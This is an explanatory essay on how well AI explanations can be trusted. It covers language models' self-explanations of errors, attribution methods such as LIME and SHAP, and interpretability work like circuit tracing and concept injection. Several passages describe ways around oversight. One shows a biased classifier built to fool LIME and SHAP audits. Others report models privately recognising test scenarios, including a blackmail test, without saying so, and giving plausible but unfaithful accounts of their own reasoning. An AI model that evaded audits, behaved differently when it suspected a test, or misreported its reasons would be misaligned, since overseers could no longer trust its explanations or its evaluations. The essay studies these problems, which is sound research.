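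When the researchers did not ask for a small change, the seven models' suggestions on the income data were valid 97% of the time, but often so large that they explained very little. When asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered in 46% of cases by describing the biggest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer doesn't show what smaller change would have been enough.

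When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, validity on the income data fell to 36%. Across all the datasets, the models found a smallest valid change only 14.9% of the time. Unstable answers were not the main reason for the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed every time.

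In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that succeeded. When the models first had to identify the key evidence for their answers, their edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but less likely to change the answers. Readers would probably find these explanations more plausible, although they were less faithful.

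These failures are compatible with the gains in prediction. Predicting an answer often requires knowing only which details matter and in which direction, while finding a minimal change requires knowing exactly where the answer flips. A doctor may know that high blood pressure worries her without knowing the reading at which she would change her diagnosis.

A model's suggestion is still useful when it is easy to test. The engineer can ask the billing agent for the smallest addition to its instructions that would have prevented the bug, then run the task many times with that addition. If the bug disappears, she has a fix whether or not the agent's explanation was right.

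### Explaining an error after learning of it

People usually ask a coding agent for an explanation once they know that something went wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) studied such explanations in six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model read three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" It had to match them with their writers, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state its confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct match and asked what had led the model to its choices.

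The texts went against stereotype. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets. When the models received no information about where the texts came from, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of them correctly. DeepSeek V4 matched 23%, below the 33% expected from random guessing, with an average confidence of 88%.

DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations after the correct match was known. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, and in the examples Lee read, it used these words about its own reasoning. Claude Fable 5 used such words in 18 of 96 explanations. DeepSeek V4 also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

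DeepSeek V4 also had more errors to explain. Without background information, it made at least one error in 39 of 42 sessions, while Claude Fable 5 did so in 3 of 36. But the number of errors can't fully explain the difference, because the older GPT-4o made errors in 35 of 42 sessions and used such a word in only 2 of its 114 explanations. The models evidently differ in how readily they criticise themselves, and this readiness was a poor indicator of how well they judged the texts.

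Lee did not test whether the diagnosis of stereotyping was true. It may well have been, because DeepSeek V4 usually gave the formal answer to one of the adults. But anyone who saw the three texts and both the wrong and right matches could have suggested the same diagnosis. The PocketOS agent's confession had the same weakness. DeepSeek V4 could also read the reasons it had given for each match earlier in the session.

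Another of Lee's conditions provides an indirect test. In some sessions, the instructions said that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. If a model's only problem was overlooking this, the added sentence should have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4, the model that most often described its errors as stereotyping, went from 23% to 18%, which was not a statistically detectable change. A warning about a closely related mistake therefore did not detectably help it, although a warning that named the stereotype might have worked better.

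DeepSeek V4 started each session afresh and could not see its earlier explanations, so the study does not show that it failed to learn from them. Testing whether the model can learn from its explanations would require giving it new texts by other writers in the same session, after it had diagnosed its error. Lee also used only three texts on one subject, counted words without checking how each was used, and did not give the task to people. The results are a reason to read a model's confession with caution, but the percentages may not apply to other tasks.

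Coding agents also start each session with no memory of earlier ones unless someone saves information for them. An agent that apologises for overlooking time zones can write the same bug the next morning, so the team has to add the lesson to the agent's instructions or to the tests, and check that it works.

### Why the results differ

The three methods can produce different results for the same explanation. Suppose the billing agent caused the bug partly by copying the date comparison from an old file and partly by treating the stored times as local. Afterwards it says only that it assumed the times were local. A hint test would count this as a failure because the agent did not mention the file. A prediction test could count it as a success because a reader would correctly expect the agent to convert the times if the request mentioned UTC. However good the explanation was, the agent could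 make the same error again if the team closed the session without changing anything.

Hint tests measure omission, prediction tests measure how much a reader learns about later behaviour, and explanations given after an error is revealed concern correction. A low score on one can occur with a high score on another. The studies used different models and tasks, and none applied all three methods to the same explanations, so it is unclear how often the results would conflict.

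An engineer should therefore not treat the agent's explanation as a complete list of causes. That it doesn't mention the old file is not evidence that the file was harmless. She can use the explanation to choose which change to test first, such as correcting the agent's belief about UTC, and then test removing the old file separately.

Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would be as informative when a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons. Their models had no clear incentive to do so when explaining a decision about a patient's heart. A coding agent that has just charged customers twice may have one if its training rewarded explanations that satisfied the user. The tests described here are among the ways to measure whether training can instead make such explanations more accurate.

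## Explanations computed from outside the model: methods, tests and impossibility results

Investigators can measure how a coding agent's output depends on its input instead of asking the agent for its reasons. An attribution method does this by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For the billing bug, the output could be the probability of the token `date`, and the input parts could be the sentences of the request, the files the agent had opened and the code it had already written.

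Some attribution methods only run the model on altered inputs. Others also use its weights, but only to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Neither kind identifies the steps between input and output.

### How the scores work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one around a single input. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results. It chooses the formula g that minimises:

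Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the network's output for an altered copy x′, and g(x′) is the formula's output for the same copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original application, and Ω(g) penalises formulas with many terms. If income has a large positive coefficient in the formula, LIME's explanation is that income counted strongly in the applicant's favour.

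The altered copies are generated at random, so a second run can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds features to the input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each feature arrives. With n features, the score of feature i is:

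φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose two features of the billing project affect the probability of `date`. Feature A is an old file containing the faulty date comparison, and feature B is a variable name that lacks the word "utc".

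| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With A | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If it comes after B, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. A's score is the average of the two gains, 0.45. B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

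The scores don't show that B matters four times as much when A is present. A second model with probabilities of 0.2 with neither feature, 0.65 with A, 0.45 with B and 0.9 with both would produce the same scores, even though its features don't interact. If the engineer deletes the old file, the probability of the bug falls to 0.3 in the first model and 0.45 in the second, and she can't tell from the scores which to expect.

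She also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. She can delete a file, but deleting a variable name would break the code, so she has to replace it with another name. The replacement is called the baseline, and a different baseline can give different scores. Twenty features have over a million combinations, so SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates Shapley values from a sample of them.

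### Randomising the network

For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. People often trust a map because it highlights the object they expected.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains the network should change as the learned weights are removed. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random.

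A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Results were mixed for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. After several layers were randomized, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the prediction no longer matched those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a neural network.

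*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. But both studies had to compare several networks to find this out, which someone looking at a single convincing map can't do.

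### Disguising a biased model

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, many of which resemble no real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this to hide a racist classifier. They started with records of 6,172 defendants from Florida and a rule that predicted high risk for African Americans and low risk for everyone else. They then trained a second program to recognise the altered records that LIME or SHAP generates. The combined system applied the racist rule to records that looked real and used an irrelevant feature, which the researchers had invented, for records that looked altered.

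LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. For one defendant, the disguise changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to zero. SHAP was harder to fool, but the disguise still removed race from first place for 84% of defendants. On real records, the system built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly racist rule in every case, and the one built to fool SHAP did so in 91% of cases.

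Somebody had to build this disguise deliberately, and there is no reason to expect one in an ordinary coding model. The experiment is still relevant to ordinary models because they can also behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs, such as a program with random words missing, and the scores will partly reflect that behaviour. A regulator could have exposed the racist system by comparing its decisions about real defendants of different races.

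### When methods disagree

Users who distrust one method may try another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed the bankruptcy counting against it.

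The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients. On a network that sorts news by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in both lists at the same rank. The methods agreed more on models with only a few input features. LIME and SHAP also agreed closely on images when both scored large patches instead of single pixels.

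Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the billing example, adding the old file to a project without the vague variable name raises the probability of the bug by 0.3. Deleting it from the actual project lowers the probability by 0.6, and the file's Shapley value is 0.45. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a user who doesn't know what each method measures will think they contradict each other. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but agreement is not evidence that the scores are faithful.

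Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Signal or noise?* compared accurate heart-recording classifiers trained from different random starting weights. The correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. Each map might be faithful to its own network, but a doctor couldn't rely on any one of them to show where a disease appears in the recording.

For a similar reason, a score can describe a model correctly and still mislead users about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a substantial score even though its readings are unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that behave this way, and treats this as a defect. It is one if the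 user wants to learn what is related to the signal. But someone investigating the model's errors would want to know that it uses the second sensor, since a fault there would spoil its predictions.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, researchers studying clinical trials concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this case and proves that an important class of attribution methods does not justify such conclusions.

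The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If a model adds a function of income to a function of age, for instance, income must get the same score as it would from the income function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

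The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness then requires the score for income to equal the output at the applicant's income minus the output at zero. If both outputs are 0.5, the score is zero, whether a slightly higher income would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

A nonzero score is no more informative. Changing the model's output at zero income changes the score but not the output for people who earn about as much as the applicant. In general, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features.

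Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether more income would raise a model's output. She wants a rule that detects when the output would rise and rarely gives a false alarm when it would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule, the detection rate she can guarantee across all possible models is no higher than her worst false-alarm rate, so no rule can guarantee better results than tossing a coin.

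The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

The theorem limits what a user can be sure of from the scores when she knows nothing else about the model, though not every score is misleading. If she knows that the model is linear, she can use the scores to work out how it responds. The theorem doesn't cover LIME. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly describe the effect of small enough changes. And it applies to features with many possible values, whereas a file is either in the project or not. Even so, the engineer's Shapley values failed to show what deleting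 the old file would do.

The scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They measured how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The networks were small, and none were language models.

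Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, without false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply when many features change together, and ten features would take about 20,000.

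### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use opaque models for such decisions if they can use models simple enough to read. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

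Even an explanation that matches every output can misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, the formula could reproduce COMPAS's predictions by using race even though COMPAS does not.

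Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. A model with three if-then rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

This is a good argument against COMPAS, but it doesn't offer a replacement for coding agents. Rudin's evidence about accuracy comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, where simple and complex models often perform equally well. The next token of a program can depend on thousands of earlier ones, and nobody has a model that writes code as language models do and is simple enough to read.

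Some researchers are trying to build part of the explanation into a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which routes much of each prediction through more than 33,000 named concepts. The rest comes from unnamed features and a remainder, and all these contributions add up exactly to the model's score for each token. Its training included text with hidden tokens, so researchers can hide part of the input to see what changes without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

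Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After its main training, it solved only 4.9% of HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of mathematics and code in the training data, and they added more later. The low score therefore doesn't show that readable concepts make a model bad at programming. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

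Rudin's standard does suit one part of the billing case, the program itself. A team can require an agent to write short, readable code, regardless of what happens inside the model. Readable code helps only if reviewers read it closely, and in this case a colleague approved the faulty comparison.

### Attribution for generated code

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution to code with a tool called CodeQ. To explain one token, CodeQ starts with no context and restores earlier tokens one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the probability of the token being explained. It stops when the model makes the same prediction as it did with the full context. In one example, the tokens CodeQ selected to explain an `else` included `if`, `self` and a line break. CodeQ then sorts the tokens into categories, such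 as loops or punctuation, and combines the results from thousands of samples.

Khati and colleagues chose this approach partly because SHAP takes a lot of computation. They estimate that one common version needs about 3,048 runs of the model to explain a single token when the input has 500 tokens. By the same formula, explaining the token `date` would take more than 200,000 runs if the agent had read 100,000 tokens.

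They tested CodeQ on a model with 110 million weights, tiny by current standards, and concluded that the model relies much more on surface features of code than on the code's logic. In the basic test, punctuation appeared among the influential tokens about 140 times as often as loops. But programs contain far more punctuation than loops, and the counts do not correct for this, so the finding may reflect the makeup of Python code as much as the model's behavior. When tokens from loops did appear, their typical probability score was higher than that of punctuation, 0.092 against 0.058.

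The researchers also asked 37 people which tokens they thought were responsible for the model's output. For code completion, the average overlap with CodeQ's choices was 0.074, meaning that about one in 14 of the tokens chosen by either people or CodeQ was chosen by both. The model's apparent reasons would therefore surprise programmers, but CodeQ could still be right, because people can only guess what influenced a network.

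Another limitation of CodeQ is that its explanations describe a retrained model, which may not work quite like the original. A language model may behave erratically when most of its context is missing, so Khati and colleagues trained theirs further on text with random gaps before computing explanations.

### Tests on larger language models

Attribution is harder to interpret when the input includes text the model has just written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that one method can produce different maps for the same model and text, depending on whether the user wants to explain the next token or the response to the prompt. If the engineer asks what led to `date`, the highest score may go to `last_charge.`, which the agent had just written. That could be correct, but it wouldn't tell her which file or sentence prompted the agent to write that line.

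*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through the generated text to the answer. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. On two models with about 8 billion weights, tracing beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. This is good evidence that direct scores miss influence that passes through the model's own text. But the comparisons only show that tracing is better than direct attribution, and it may still miss much of what matters.

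Deletion tests also have weaknesses. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that an attribution method can do well in some tests just because its scores leave more of the input in place. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that models can often produce plausible text from memory when the important sentences are gone. The billing agent might write the same comparison from memory after the engineer deletes the old file, even if the file influenced the first version. Some tests are also small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared LIME and several other methods on six models but only seven prompts.

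The scores in an explanation may be guesses rather than measurements. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compares FeatureSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with importance scores that GPT-5-mini assigned to each feature when asked. The instructions required GPT-5-mini's scores to add up to exactly 1. Guesses can meet that condition, so an engineer who receives a table of scores should ask whether anyone ran the model on changed inputs to get them.

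### Scores and direct tests of a coding error

Attribution scores are most useful when there are too many possible causes to test. An agent may have read hundreds of files before it wrote `last_charge.date()`, and the engineer can't test every combination of them. She can use the scores to make a shortlist, perhaps with the old file at the top. The scores can also point her to something she wouldn't have suspected, such as a comment in an unrelated file.

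She should then test the shortlist directly. If the old file and the variable name seem the most likely causes, she can run the task with both, with each alone and with neither. A hundred runs of each version would estimate the four probabilities to within about 10 percentage points, and she would see the interaction that the Shapley values did not show.

Testing all the combinations also protects her from a mistake she could make by removing one factor at a time. Suppose that either the file or the name is enough by itself to raise the probability of the bug from 0.2 to 0.9. Removing just one would leave the probability at 0.9, so she might wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the bug. Shapley values would give each a score of 0.35.

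Direct testing is the only option when an error is caused by something missing from the input. Attribution methods score only what is in the input, and the request for the billing program contained nothing about UTC. The scores can't show what adding a sentence about UTC would have done, but the engineer can add one and run the task again.

If she has the model's weights, she can also test the effect of changing a single token. *TokenScope* (Fard, 2026) presents a tool that records how confident the model was at each step and which other tokens were likely. The user can choose one of the alternatives and let the model continue from there. The engineer could replace `date` with `astimezone` and see whether the rest of the program is correct or the same error appears a few lines later.

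She would learn from these tests what to change, but they might not show whether the network copied the comparison from the old file or treated the file as a sign that stored times were local. She could try to distinguish between these explanations by testing more versions of the file, but measuring the network's activations is more direct.

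## Measurements inside the model

An engineer who has a model's weights can record its activations during a task, then compare them with the model's generated explanation of how it did the task. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 for a simple addition problem.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers at once, without writing out any steps. They found two calculations running side by side. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit:

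| | Estimating the size | Finding the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | The number to add is near 57 | The number to add ends in 9 |
| Combining the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave.

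When asked how it got this answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the calculations that Lindsey and colleagues found involve no carrying. The researchers also checked whether the model had added differently in the conversation where it gave this explanation, and found the same two calculations.

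The model's account is partly right, because it did combine the 6 and the 9. But anyone who knew only the question and the answer could have written the same account. The same is true of the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a separate process, which gave it different methods from those it describes.

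In other cases, a model's explanation matches its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model's written reasoning was faithful, and the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, the written reasoning sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of in the model's activations. When they hinted at the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to it.

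### How circuit tracing works

The method behind these findings is called circuit tracing. A neural network computes in layers, each of which works on the results of earlier ones. Its units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute to reproduce the neurons' output. It is made of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features.

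Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. To label addition features, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's response. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 produces a regular pattern.

For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. The total input to a feature t is:

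input to t = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t on that prompt. The contributions form an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers keep only the most influential parts, which typically removes about 90% of the graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

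Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. When Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

Researchers tested the model's feature for adding 6 and 9 on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, and the feature is active although the text contains no sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the original model uses the feature to find the last digit of a sum.

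Tracing leaves much out. The best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next token as that model on only 50% of test prompts. When the researchers study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also does not explain why a network draws on one earlier token rather than another. In the billing case, it might show that information from the old file contributed to the token `date`, but not why the network drew on that file.

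Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The method may have missed a carrying step in the addition, but the two calculations it found are enough to produce 95 without one.

### Concept injection

The addition study shows that a model can be wrong about its own computation, but it doesn't rule out that the model has some access to that computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

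Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, so the model can't have inferred its state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state before it says so. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model would fail the fourth criterion if it began "I am thinking about" and the stimulation only then pushed it into adding "love".

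Lindsey obtained the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the activations just before the model answered the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly.

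Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. None of the commercial models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. False alarms were common in some versions trained to avoid refusals and in models that had received only the initial training on text. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but said that the ocean remained calm.

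The injections did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that they did not simply make the model more likely to say yes. The explanation in the prompt seems to have mattered more. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a coding agent why it wrote a line. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and in its next reply the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations.

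This is evidence against the strongest form of Sarkar's argument, in which a model's later explanation can reflect its earlier computation only by luck. It also shows that an explanation can depend on the model's earlier activations and still be false, because the model claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had inserted. The same might be true of the billing agent's statement that it meant to write `.date()`.

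Lindsey says failures of introspection remain the norm, and that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

### Detecting that something is odd

In Lindsey's main test, each trial was either normal or included an injection, so a model that noticed only that something was odd could do as well as one that noticed a change in its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. They used open-weight models because people outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's activations.

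When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", their results were like Claude's. They detected a fair number of injections and rarely reported one on normal trials, but they often reported one when only the prompt was unusual. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

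Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may detect irregularities in general. They consider success in Lindsey's test insufficient to establish introspection, but don't claim that models lack it. Lindsey's models also had to name the injected concept, which they could not do just by detecting an irregularity. But the injection makes a model more likely to produce the concept's name, so the two effects together might lead to a correct answer.

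Accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports could be accurate and depend directly on the activations, but the rule would have no representation of its own state.

If an old file made the billing agent more likely to use `.date()`, but the agent reported a disturbance in its own processing, the engineer investigating the error would look for the cause inside the model instead of in the file.

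Models also seem to have little control over their activations without a cue in the text. Lindsey found that models told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence did represent aquariums internally, but the instruction named the concept. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) gave no such cue. They had four open-weight models write the same sentence 50 times and try to raise a score, without telling the models that it was computed from their activations. Any effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

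### Where accurate self-reports come from

Researchers can also test whether a report is grounded by checking whether it draws on the same parts of the network as the behaviour it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried this with models whose preferences they had set. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. For example, it might choose for Gregor Samsa between two washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers picked each character's numerical weights for the attributes at random, so that the model could not guess them from common sense. The training examples included choices but never the weights themselves.

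The researchers tested the model at two points in its training:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its choices with the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of its stated weights with its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The earlier version made good choices but could not describe how it made them. The later version could describe how it made its choices, although nobody had trained it to. The researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network.

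Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored in layers early enough for the parts of the network that produce words to use it. They tested this with Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. The model did not learn to report accurately when they trained all 40, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models, with both models in each pair trained on the same character. Both chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers measured which parts of the trained additions mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between these two measurements was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting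 relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49, whose output comes too late for layer 38 to use.

This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a correct answer, and nobody has to understand the report to make the comparison. But the preferences were simple, and the researchers had trained them into the models. A preference stored in the weights also affects many decisions, while the billing agent's supposed assumption about local time might have arisen only once, from the files it read that day. Atkinson and colleagues did not study reports about single events.

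### Natural language autoencoders

Circuit tracing produces graphs that a specialist has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a copy of the model to describe activations in words. It receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. A second copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original activations. The researchers measure success as:

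fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activations would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model was reading, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the first copy for descriptions that helped the second rebuild the activations, and trained the second to rebuild them better. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

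This reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. But when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly. This suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

The descriptions often mention things the model has not said. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar signs of suspicion in 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced any. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, but under 1% in ordinary conversations.

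These percentages are useful only for comparison. The researchers counted a run if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned a test, so checking more tokens would have raised the rates. Still, when they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, most of the rates fell and none rose. This also matters for replaying an incident in a simulation, because the model may recognise the simulation without saying so and act differently.

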